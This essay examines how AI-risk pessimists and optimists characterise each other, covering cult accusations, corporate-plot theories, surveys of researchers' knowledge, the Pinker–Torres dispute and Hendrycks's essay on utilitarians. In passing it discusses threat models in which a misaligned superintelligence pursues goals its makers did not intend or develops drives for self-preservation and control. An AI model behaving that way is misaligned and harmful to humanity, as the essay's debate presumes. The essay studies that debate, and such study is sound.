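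The essay is less accurate about how typical the view is. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the same book, writes that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. He contrasts them with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Someone can put the risk at 15% without a theory that makes sharp predictions, simply because they doubt that anyone has a reliable theory of why things will be fine.

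Tristan Katz, another commenter on the forum, made a similar complaint. Katz agreed that no single text speaks for the whole field, but thought the normal response was to read several and answer the best version of the argument. Katz also called the alien preferences a distraction, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Yarrow Bouchard, who admired the essay, replied that this was a different argument from the one in the book. Bouchard was right, but also conceded that refuting the book doesn't refute the field. Barnett and colleagues set out to answer "our critics" but answered only two of them. As a reply to AI-risk pessimists in general, their essay is a weak man, although they were unusually clear about which critics they were answering.

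### Cults, counter-cultures and worldviews

Barnett and colleagues use the word "theology" to mean that Yudkowsky and Soares theorise about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, rely on allegories and long chains of abstract reasoning, and conclude that the world will end. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, since it at least starts from observation. They also warn that it would be unfair to dismiss the two men simply by calling them religious leaders.

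Andreessen was much less careful. In his 2023 essay, he called the AI-risk movement a cult in the long tradition of sects that expect an imminent apocalypse. His evidence was mostly that the movement resembles those sects, though he also noted that California has produced many cults. Accelerationists were still calling the movement a cult in September 2026.

The resemblance between AI-risk warnings and apocalyptic religion is weak evidence that the warnings are wrong. Warnings about nuclear war also predict destruction and offer salvation through a change of behaviour, and nuclear missiles are real. The word "cult" should describe a group whose members can't question the leader and find it hard to leave, not just one that seems strange and alarming.

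There is a little evidence for this, since Yudkowsky does have an unusual standing. Bouchard, who can't stand his manner, describes him as deeply revered on LessWrong. But people in this community also argue with him and make fun of him. Alexander's review describes MIRI as "a group of loosely-organized weird people", one of whom refuses to stop wearing a sparkly top hat in public. A member who liked the Mechanize essay shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum at Bouchard's urging, and Scientologists probably wouldn't do the equivalent.

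Yudkowsky has also changed his mind about major questions. He originally wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. In the comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, he recalls realising in 2001 that alignment might be a problem, and admitting it to the main donor, who had been funding him to build superintelligence quickly. In the early 2020s he announced that technical research on alignment wouldn't be finished in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning the public. But both changes made him more worried, so they aren't much evidence that he would change his mind in the other direction.

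Asking pessimists whether they accept a label like "religious" or "cult" settles little, because hardly anyone in a cult calls it one. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious in any way. Yudkowsky answered no, and added that humanity should treat religion as a mistake and just say "Oops".

William Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, also began with "cult" but later changed it to "counter culture". The new term is clearly better, because a counter-culture has its own heroes and slang and is at odds with mainstream opinion, but doesn't need a leader or rules against leaving. That's a recognisable description of the people who gathered around LessWrong in the San Francisco Bay Area, but not of Turing Award winners like Hinton and Bengio, or of the many researchers who told AI Impacts that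 the risk was at least 10%.

The mildest portrayal is that pessimists have a worldview. Sigal Samuel made this case for Vox in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. She compares the debate to the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. She found many of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments "alarmingly compelling", and also found the arguments of people who think AI is a normal technology, like electricity, compelling, but she couldn't seriously entertain both views at once. She concluded that these were two worldviews, each a bundle of assumptions, evidence, methods of prediction and values that fit together so neatly that a faulty part is hard to notice.

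Samuel applies the word to both camps, but her headline applies it only to the doomers. The headline also denies that they are making an argument, although she spends much of the essay on their arguments. Someone who read only the headline would come away with a caricature that isn't in the essay.

"Worldview" passes the three tests fairly easily. Both camps have identifiable members, the description suits many of their careful advocates, and a pessimist could accept it without much embarrassment. But it becomes a criticism only when someone points out which part of the worldview is wrong. Samuel accepts this, writing that readers have to pick each story apart. The picture of the rabbit and the duck is also a bit misleading, because nobody can see both animals at once, but a person can give one worldview a 15% chance of being right, and many people in this debate do something like that.

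Other critics trace the pessimists' ideas to films and novels. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, suggests that the Bay Area's fears are "informed by science fiction as opposed to engineering". Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, tells her that the public debate is a clown show. He says people are stirring up fear with the idea, which he calls complete nonsense, that AI systems will come alive, realise they're being exploited, decide that humans are infesting the earth and wipe them out.

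The scenario Kaplan describes is nonsense, and it's very hard to find a careful pessimist who believes it. The argument that Barnett and colleagues attribute to Yudkowsky and Soares involves no awakening, resentment or judgement on humanity. Kaplan doesn't attribute his version to anyone. He may be describing what frightened members of the public imagine, and he could well be right about that. But the headline presents his piece as a refutation of "AI doomers", which turns it into a hollow man. Kaplan has nearly five decades of experience in the field and takes some of the dangers of AI agents seriously, including those to cybersecurity, so it would have been more useful to hear what he thinks of the real argument.

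### Baptists, bootleggers and the corporate plot

Andreessen's 2023 essay also gave the best-known version of the accusation that pessimists serve business interests. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported Prohibition in the United States because they thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In the AI version, the Baptists sincerely think AI is dangerous, while the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen suspected that some of the Baptists were bootleggers too, since universities and activist groups pay them to worry about AI.

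Andreessen had some evidence for this. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, and companies with many lawyers can get a licence more easily. Andreessen also had a precedent in the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest American banks grew even bigger. But he invests in AI start-ups, so he had an interest of his own in avoiding such rules.

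By the autumn of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for ways to slow down, or "pace", the development of the most advanced AI, and critics again accused AI companies of using talk of danger to serve their own interests. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of this accusation. In one, the companies are advertising, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to do office work. In another, they are distracting the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which the companies persuade the government that only a few well-connected firms can be trusted with so dangerous a product.

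These stories tend to come from people who disagree about nearly everything else. People who work on present harms, and who generally want more regulation, often make the complaint about distraction, while accelerationists, who want less regulation, prefer the story about capture. Combining these stories into a single theory and attributing it to "the optimists" would be unfair.

Alexander thinks that all three are clearly false, and gives three reasons.

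The first is that experts who don't represent an AI company are just as worried. Alexander cites the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents are mostly academics, and Hinton and Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Alexander also cites people who gave up money to speak out. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic.

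This is strong evidence against a plot, although Alexander overstates it in places. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, a sentence or two after mentioning that Hinton had to quit Google. He also asserts that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside them. That is a claim about rates, and a list of resignations can't establish it, because people who resign over a danger are bound to be worried about it. But his argument doesn't need that claim, because if the alarm were only a sales technique, so many people would have no reason to keep raising it after they had stopped profiting from it.

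His second reason is that the company leaders were worried before they had companies. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation about strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei told a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped rival AI organisations could cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested OpenAI could avert an arms race by building a coalition of labs. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

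This shows pretty conclusively that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell Claude. But it doesn't refute Andreessen's theory, which always allowed for sincere Baptists, since the bootleggers only need them to be useful. The story about Brockman even fits the theory rather well, because in it a believer and a businessman work in the same office.

The third reason is that the plots, if real, would be very dumb. This reason has some merit. Warning customers that a product may kill them is an odd way to sell it, and a company that wants light regulation shouldn't ask to be slowed down. But companies adopt dumb strategies fairly often, so this reason is weaker than the evidence about what people believed and when.

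A more modest version of the accusation survives all three. In the comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Bouchard calls it silly to think that AI safety is a deliberate lie to attract investment, but suspects that people at AI companies have some incentive to talk up doom. Exaggerating the danger of AI also exaggerates its power, which makes the company look more valuable. This incentive requires no conspiracy and could affect an honest person, and it doesn't show whether the danger is real. The best way to check an accusation of regulatory capture is to read the rules a company supports and see whether they would burden its smaller rivals more than the company itself.

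In the same thread, a commenter dismissed the founders of Mechanize as too financially motivated to trust. Bouchard then pointed out that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money might stop if they announced that the risk was very low. Bouchard wasn't accusing them of being bought, but showing that anyone could make the commenter's argument against MIRI too.

Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, answered that these sums are ordinary in the AI industry, where a safety researcher at OpenAI might start at more than $310,000 plus a lot of equity. Kwa added that Barnett will probably be a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds. Another commenter, David T, thought this missed how high the salaries were by any standard outside the industry, and that people can make money from believing AI is important whichever side they take.

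Yudkowsky explained that a donor had separately given him some cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. Barnett, though an opponent of Yudkowsky, called the claim that money meaningfully influences Yudkowsky's views "very weak". He guessed that Yudkowsky could earn as much doing something unrelated to AI risk, and argued that people's friends and colleagues influence their opinions far more than money does. This defence deserves a lot of weight because an opponent volunteered it.

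Pessimists, in turn, accuse the AI industry of being behind the talk of a plot. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) examined Twitter activity after Coxon's resignation. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another tied AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

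Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the White House. They included the industry-affiliated groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Andreessen's own firm, which pays for some of the political advocacy. Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a well-funded influence campaign applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it considers recklessness at AI companies, so he belongs to the movement under attack. But he concedes that many well-funded groups are spreading the message about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism. He also names critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left.

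Johnston's evidence shows that people with an interest in avoiding regulation posted a lot of hostile tweets, but not that anyone coordinated them. Coxon's thread got 173 million views, so one would expect a sudden burst of criticism even without coordination. Johnston also searched specifically for accounts that were pushing the backlash, so he can't tell what share of all scepticism about AI risk came from them. And dismissing the pessimists' critics because of who retweets them is as unfair as dismissing pessimists because of who pays them.

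The corporate plot is a poor description of the typical pessimist. Some pessimists do run AI companies, and it's reasonable to watch what those companies lobby for. But Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid the companies' most important work, by force if necessary, which would hurt their business.

### Gloomy by nature

The remaining accusation is that pessimists are just the sort of people who expect disaster. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, for example, the blogger daveshap argues that people pay more attention to threats than to good news because our ancestors needed to remember a surprise tiger more than a windfall of fruit. According to the post, "Doomers like Tegmark and Yudkowsky" became famous by talking about threats and took the fame as a sign that they were right. The post claims that their wealth and status now depend on doom, so they keep selling it.

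Hardly any of this is evidence about Tegmark or Yudkowsky, since everyone, including optimists like Andreessen, is descended from people who avoided tigers. At most, the story about our ancestors explains why audiences listen to warnings, not why people give them. daveshap also describes Tegmark as a niche scientist before his "Doom PR stunt", presumably the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but Tegmark's book about AI had been a bestseller in 2017.

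Better evidence for this accusation exists, and some of it comes from the pessimists themselves. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) begins with Yudkowsky's announcement on 1 April 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in it he wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". Alexander, while defending Amodei, describes him at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia", so at least one prominent pessimist does seem to have an anxious temperament.

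Bouchard also noticed that many people who expect human-level AI soon put the chance of doom between 1% and 30% and think a wonderful future is much more likely. Yet they talk about doom constantly and hardly ever describe the wonderful future. Bouchard suspects this is because warnings sound serious and intelligent, while hopes sound naive. A more innocent explanation is that people generally discuss the things they think they can prevent.

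Pessimism is hard to explain by temperament, since Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, began as an enthusiast. He spent his early career trying to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, and he told Samuel that he still considers it humanity's only hope of eventually settling the galaxies. He became pessimistic later, after he had studied the problem and decided that nobody knew how to solve it. He may be wrong about that, but he seems to have reached his view by reasoning rather than by temperament. Temperament also doesn't easily explain why many net optimists in the AI Impacts survey still saw a real chance of something extremely bad.

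Cowen's suggestion that long discussions of AI make people gloomier than they should be is more promising, because someone could test it by asking people for their estimates before and after such a discussion. A claim about someone's character is much harder to test, because critics would have to show that pessimists also expect the worst about other things, such as pandemics or their own careers, and that they did so before they heard of AI risk. Lehmann offers no such evidence when she speaks of "hysteria" in the media, and neither did Andreessen when he wrote that the believers had worked themselves into a frenzy. Without that evidence, the accusation is an insinuation, and it would be one even if every pessimist were miserable, because anxious people can still be right about a danger.

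## How pessimists portray optimists

Pessimists, for their part, tend to suspect optimists of not having done the reading. They also complain that optimists attack silly versions of the argument, and that people who make money from AI can't afford to worry about it. A stranger accusation is that some of the people building AI would accept human extinction if machines took over from us. (Pessimists call optimists stubborn as well, but testing that takes evidence about how people's views change over time.)

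### "They don't know the arguments"

A worried machine-learning researcher makes this accusation fairly gently in *Facing AI extinction* (2023). Before 2012, the writer assumed that colleagues had good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, the writer decided the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had settled for narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, though in the writer's experience it was often the researchers who didn't know the arguments.

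Severin Field tried to measure this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that was funding the work. About 10% (111 people) replied, and 87 of them reached the final third of the survey. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

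Field asked them how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Everyone knew what a machine-learning algorithm was, but many knew little or nothing about the safety terms:

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to get AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to check and control systems more capable than people | 58% |
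| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to adopt certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

In the abstract, Field mistakenly writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.

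People who knew the terms less well also tended to worry less. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was a weak −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Some other gaps look bigger. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

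The correlation doesn't show that reading about AI risk makes people worry. Worrying could just as easily lead people to read. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has much more reason to learn the vocabulary of the people trying to prevent it than someone who thinks the danger is a century away. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about, and we shouldn't expect all of them to have studied concepts like coherent extrapolated volition.

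Some of the correlation also comes from how Field recruited participants. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship for people who work on AI safety, so they were bound to be both knowledgeable and worried. Their average answers also seem to come from only seven people, since every average is a multiple of one-seventh. A correlation among the academics alone would be more informative.

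Knowing a term is also different from knowing an argument. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with the phrase "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. At least one in seven must therefore have more or less accepted the idea while barely knowing its name. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others. An optimist could use that to argue that pessimism comes from not understanding how the systems work, but this would be just as bad as a pessimist arguing that optimism comes from not understanding the risks.

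In one part of the survey, Field tested whether information changes minds by randomly giving each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever reading people got. This counts against the view that optimists just need to hear the arguments, but only about 22 people per reading finished, which is too few to rule out a modest effect, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes doesn't teach people much.

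In the larger AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought little about the subject had the same median estimate as everyone else, which counts against the accusation.

Some prominent critics have also encountered the arguments. AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part in its survey. He read the questions and declined, explaining in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He may be wrong about the questions, but he knew the perspective well enough to recognise it and object to it. Barnett and colleagues also quoted Yudkowsky and Soares at length before disagreeing with them.

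Even allowing for a small sample, Field's evidence supports the claim that many AI researchers don't know the safety literature. The further claim that this is why they aren't worried is a guess, and it is often false of the best-known optimists.

### Pinker and the village of straw men

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a different kind of sceptic, who has read something about AI risk but has met only the weaker arguments, and so feels justified in dismissing the whole subject. Pessimists often put the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in this category. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter “Existential Threats”*, by Émile Torres, who studied such threats, examines part of that chapter of Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) sentence by sentence. Torres accused Pinker of misusing quotations, selecting convenient evidence and attacking "a small village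 of straw men". Torres also published a shorter version in Salon, *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (2019).

In the most damaging example, Pinker listed Russell among experts who publicly doubted that advanced AI threatened an existential catastrophe. When Torres asked Russell about this, Russell called it "an incorrect characterization". He was right, and Pinker could have found this out from Russell's published work. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published two years before Pinker's book, Russell mocked people who say we can just switch the machines off, as if a superintelligence would be too stupid to think of that.

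Pinker quotes Russell in the passage on AI, which he adapted for Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. Russell had remarked that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes this as describing how engineers already treat AI. But Russell was urging AI researchers to change their field's goals so that safety became as basic to AI as it is to bridge-building.

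Pinker replied in an email to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who published it on his blog as Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He pointed out that Russell had also given reasons for optimism, and he accused Russell of a "two-step", which consists of imagining an outlandish machine without safeguards and then announcing that it needs safeguards. This is a reasonable objection to Russell's argument. But it is an objection to someone Pinker disagrees with, so it rather confirms that Russell didn't belong on the list. (The two men later argued about it directly on a Future of Life Institute podcast, for about forty minutes.)

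Another of Torres's examples is weaker. Pinker quotes Eric Zencey as saying that apocalyptic thinking is seductive because it makes people's lives feel historically important. Torres traced the words to a 1988 essay on ecology and found that Zencey was a political economist, not an engineer as Pinker had written. Zencey told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", because he did fear an ecological apocalypse. Torres's conclusion that the quotation had come to mean the opposite of what Zencey intended goes too far. Zencey did write that thinking about doom is seductive, and Pinker quoted him as saying so. According to Pinker, Zencey accepted this in their correspondence, adding "that doesn't make it wrong". A reader would probably misjudge which side Zencey was on, but Pinker didn't change Zencey's point.

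Pinker starts with what he calls the "Robopocalypse", in which intelligent machines decide to dominate us. He argues that being clever is different from wanting power, and that people confuse the two because evolution gave us both. Torres is right to call this a straw man, because careful pessimists agree with Pinker on this point and aren't worried about an uprising of power-hungry robots.

But Torres doesn't mention in Salon that Pinker then turns to the alignment problem. Pinker describes an AI that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces because its makers used pictures of smiles to teach it about happiness. He writes, correctly, "I am not making these up." He calls these stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI yet stupid enough not to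 test it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet too stupid to understand an instruction.

Pinker's point about testing is a real argument, which Barnett and colleagues later made in more detail. His point about understanding is a straw man, though pessimists somewhat invite it with their own stories about genies. They worry that a capable AI would know exactly what people meant and pursue something else. Pinker should have seen this, since he had insisted a few paragraphs earlier that intelligence and goals are separate.

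Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, loved Steven Pinker's book and doesn't think AI is humanity's most urgent problem. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, he sets out Pinker's four arguments against worrying about AI in a single paragraph that Pinker could hardly object to, and only then explains why he finds them weak. He asks why a very intelligent system couldn't serve a goal that looks insane to us, if goals are separate from intelligence. Pinker also argues that a clever AI would still need factories and raw materials. Aaronson replies that a mammoth could have reassured itself about early humans in the same way, and would have been right for a while.

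Aaronson's review does more harm to Pinker's argument than Torres's critique, partly because Aaronson doesn't speculate about Pinker's character. Torres ends the Salon article by inviting readers to look for errors that Pinker had "perhaps intentionally concealed". Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, recommended Torres's essay and complained of a growing amount of misleading rhetoric and bad scholarship. Pinker also attacked his critic's motives, writing that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning about AI, so that the book posed "an existential threat to Phil Torres's career". That explanation doesn't fit well with Torres later becoming a well-known critic of longtermism, a philosophy that inspires much of the work on existential risk.

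Torres also wrote that no notable scholar considered humanity "screwed" in the sense of being certain to go extinct within decades or centuries. Yudkowsky's current estimate is close enough to certainty that this claim now seems dated.

Torres shows that Pinker misdescribed an important opponent and partly missed the main argument. This is a fair criticism of one chapter, but it isn't evidence about optimists in general. A pessimist who presented Pinker's chapter as the typical case against AI risk would be attacking a weak man.

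### Paid not to worry

Yampolskiy also makes the financial accusation. He calls the conflict of interest among AI developers "unquestionable" and thinks any ethics panel would flag it. He argues that AI researchers and technology executives earn their living from AI, that regulation might cost them money, and that, judging by history, industries don't volunteer for regulation. The AI researcher David Krueger similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies keep racing partly out of a desire to make "tons of money", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

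Huang and Andreessen do have a conflict of interest, since Huang sells AI chips and Andreessen invests in AI start-ups. According to a summary of *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, most major technology executives downplay or dismiss the risk of extinction. But a conflict of interest is only a reason to check for bias, and doesn't show that anyone is biased.

If money explained optimism, people without a stake in AI companies ought to worry more. Field's survey allows a rough comparison, since both academics and people in industry rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. People in industry agreed slightly more that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57, against 3.27 for academics) and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (3.50 against 3.09). But academics agreed slightly more that very advanced AI is too far off to worry about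 (3.18 against 2.93), that we can always turn AIs off (2.93 against 2.71) and that safety work often wastes time (2.29 against 1.86). These results give little sign that an industry salary makes people complacent. However, the industry averages seem to come from only 14 people, and plenty of academics have industry funding or hope to work in industry.

Pinker is a clearer example, because he is a psychologist and it's hard to see what he would lose if governments banned large AI models.

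The accusation that pay determines opinion also has trouble explaining people who have a stake in AI and worry anyway. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* notes that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei co-founded Anthropic and owns part of it. When Coxon's resignation set off a panic in September 2026, the public was shocked that leading AI researchers routinely discuss odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% or more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger and Nanda gave figures like these while working for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

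A common reply is that executives exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. If so, money leads Huang to call the danger nonsense and Amodei to warn about it. That may be true of both men, but since a financial motive could explain either opinion, it doesn't help anyone decide which of them is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond sensibly to critics who accuse company leaders of spreading fear to attract investment. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that people can't learn whether AI research is on track to kill people by arguing about executives' schemes. The same applies to arguing about the motives of executives who say that everything will be fine.

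A subtler and more plausible version of the accusation is that optimists could become overrepresented in parts of the industry without anyone adjusting their beliefs to suit their salary. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have an obvious reason not to take a job building it, and some who come to think so later will resign, as Coxon did. But some people join AI companies because they are worried and want to make the systems safer, so it's unclear how large the effect is.

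Asking both optimists and pessimists to disclose their investments is reasonable. The explanation that optimists are "paid not to worry" fits a few prominent investors and executives, but not most other optimists.

### Happy to be replaced

Krueger told the same committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and regard this as the next step in evolution. The day after Coxon resigned, Dan Hendrycks described a related fear in his essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement. His essay is mainly about total utilitarians at AI companies, who think the right action is whichever produces the most total wellbeing, counting every being that can feel.

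Hendrycks reasons that if AI systems become sentient, utilitarians will have to count their pleasure equally with ours. If the systems also get more pleasure than people from each watt of electricity, and can exist in much larger numbers, utilitarians would maximise wellbeing by giving them nearly everything. He cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who discuss a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of all resources and people get the rest. Hendrycks worries that, if forced to choose, utilitarians would give up a guarantee of human survival to keep open the chance of so much pleasure.

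He adds a smaller group, the accelerationists who value intelligence for its own sake and think AIs are our rightful heirs. His best example is Rich Sutton, another winner of the Turing Award. Asked about human extinction, Sutton said that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." The evidence about Google co-founder Larry Page is second-hand. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) says that Page "reportedly" called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist".

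Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. Even if the two groups don't overlap, that leaves about 85% who belong to neither. Hendrycks doesn't explain how Critch arrived at these estimates. Hendrycks also suggests that accelerationists keep quiet to protect their jobs, and gives the example of Michael Druggan, who left xAI after posting such opinions. That's plausible, but nobody can count the ones who keep quiet.

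Hardly any of this describes AI-risk optimists. The utilitarians Hendrycks names include Amodei, who puts the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10% or more, and the movement he blames, effective altruism, has funded much of the research on preventing one. His essay is largely an attack by one pessimist on others. Even the accelerationists who welcome replacement are an awkward fit, because someone who expects AI to replace humanity and approves doesn't think extinction is unlikely, only that it wouldn't be a catastrophe. LeCun and Huang, by contrast, think extinction won't happen. Pinker told Coyne that the progress he hopes for means things like eradicating diseases and reducing war, rather than colonising the universe or uploading minds to computers.

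The essay is also unfair to some of the people it does describe. Hendrycks's evidence about individuals at Anthropic mostly concerns whom they have lived with or married. Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of two central organisations in effective altruism, and Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's models, was once married to another of the movement's founders. This doesn't establish that Amodei or Askell is a total utilitarian, let alone one who would accept all of the theory's conclusions. Hendrycks concedes that possibly none of them would endorse human extinction, which leaves an accusation about what they might do in a dilemma that hasn't arisen.

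Effective altruists discussed the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. The person who shared it disagreed with its conclusions but thought it was well informed and a fairer stereotype than most. One reader objected that the movement is almost obsessively concerned about extinction, and added that a utilitarian can also favour human survival if they doubt that AIs will feel anything or fear that AIs will suffer. Another pointed out that wanting a universe full of happy AIs is a poor reason to rush, because an AI that developers had failed to align wouldn't pursue anyone's happiness, including its own.

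The portrayal does well on the three tests only for a few accelerationists. Sutton, for example, is a real person who has said these things in public and would probably accept the description. But he isn't typical of optimists, and a pessimist who implied that optimists in general are relaxed about extinction would be using him as a weak man.

### What optimistic researchers said for themselves

In 2019, Asya Bergal, Robert Long and others at AI Impacts asked five relatively optimistic researchers, Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson, why they expected advanced AI to turn out safe. Some were optimists only by comparison. Shah gave a 90% chance that AI would be safe without any extra effort from people worried about the risk, and the remaining chance of as much as 10% that things go wrong would make him a pessimist in many conversations. Christiano was among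 the researchers warning the public in September 2026.

None of the reasons that stood out to the interviewers resembles the portrayals above. The interviewees expected many small improvements instead of a sudden leap, which would give developers time to notice and fix problems. Shah called this his main reason for optimism. Others observed that many technical problems look hopeless and then get solved within about ten years. Much of this reasoning was about how institutions and engineers behave, not the details of machine learning, so a test of technical vocabulary like Field's would miss much of what the interviewees relied on.

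The interviewees did admit to ignorance, one of the faults that pessimists complain about. Many said they didn't understand MIRI's views well, and Gleave and Shah both said they understood other people's positions much less well than they would like. But the accusation is less damning than it sounds, because several interviewees worked on alignment themselves, and they attributed their ignorance to the two sides not talking enough. Christiano and Hanson could both point to debates that the participants had left unfinished.

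The interviewers thought much of the disagreement with MIRI stemmed from different expectations about what developers do when a system misbehaves. The optimists expected developers to stop and correct it, while MIRI's researchers expected them to patch the problem superficially and release the system again. Bergal suggested looking at how technology companies had handled past faults, especially when fixing them cost money in the short term.

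## Whether optimists are stubborn

Pessimists who call optimists stubborn usually mean that AI keeps doing things the optimists didn't expect, yet the optimists don't change their views. Scott Alexander accused Steven Pinker of this in October 2026, in the second of three open letters between them.

### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

Some of Pinker's social media posts annoyed Alexander, and on 20 September 2026 he wrote on X that Pinker had spent long enough calling people like him paranoid and preposterous. He thought Pinker should now defend his position in public against someone who would challenge it, and offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime".

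In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) turned Alexander down six days later. He called formal debates with an audience vote a spectator sport, because they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward zingers and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which his side won, and he didn't think anyone had learned much from it. If Alexander wanted a bet, Pinker thought it should be on predictions that people could check.

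Refusing a debate is poor evidence of stubbornness. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) mostly accepted Pinker's reasons for refusing and agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth. He had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, and he liked the idea of reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and asking "Really?" after each sentence.

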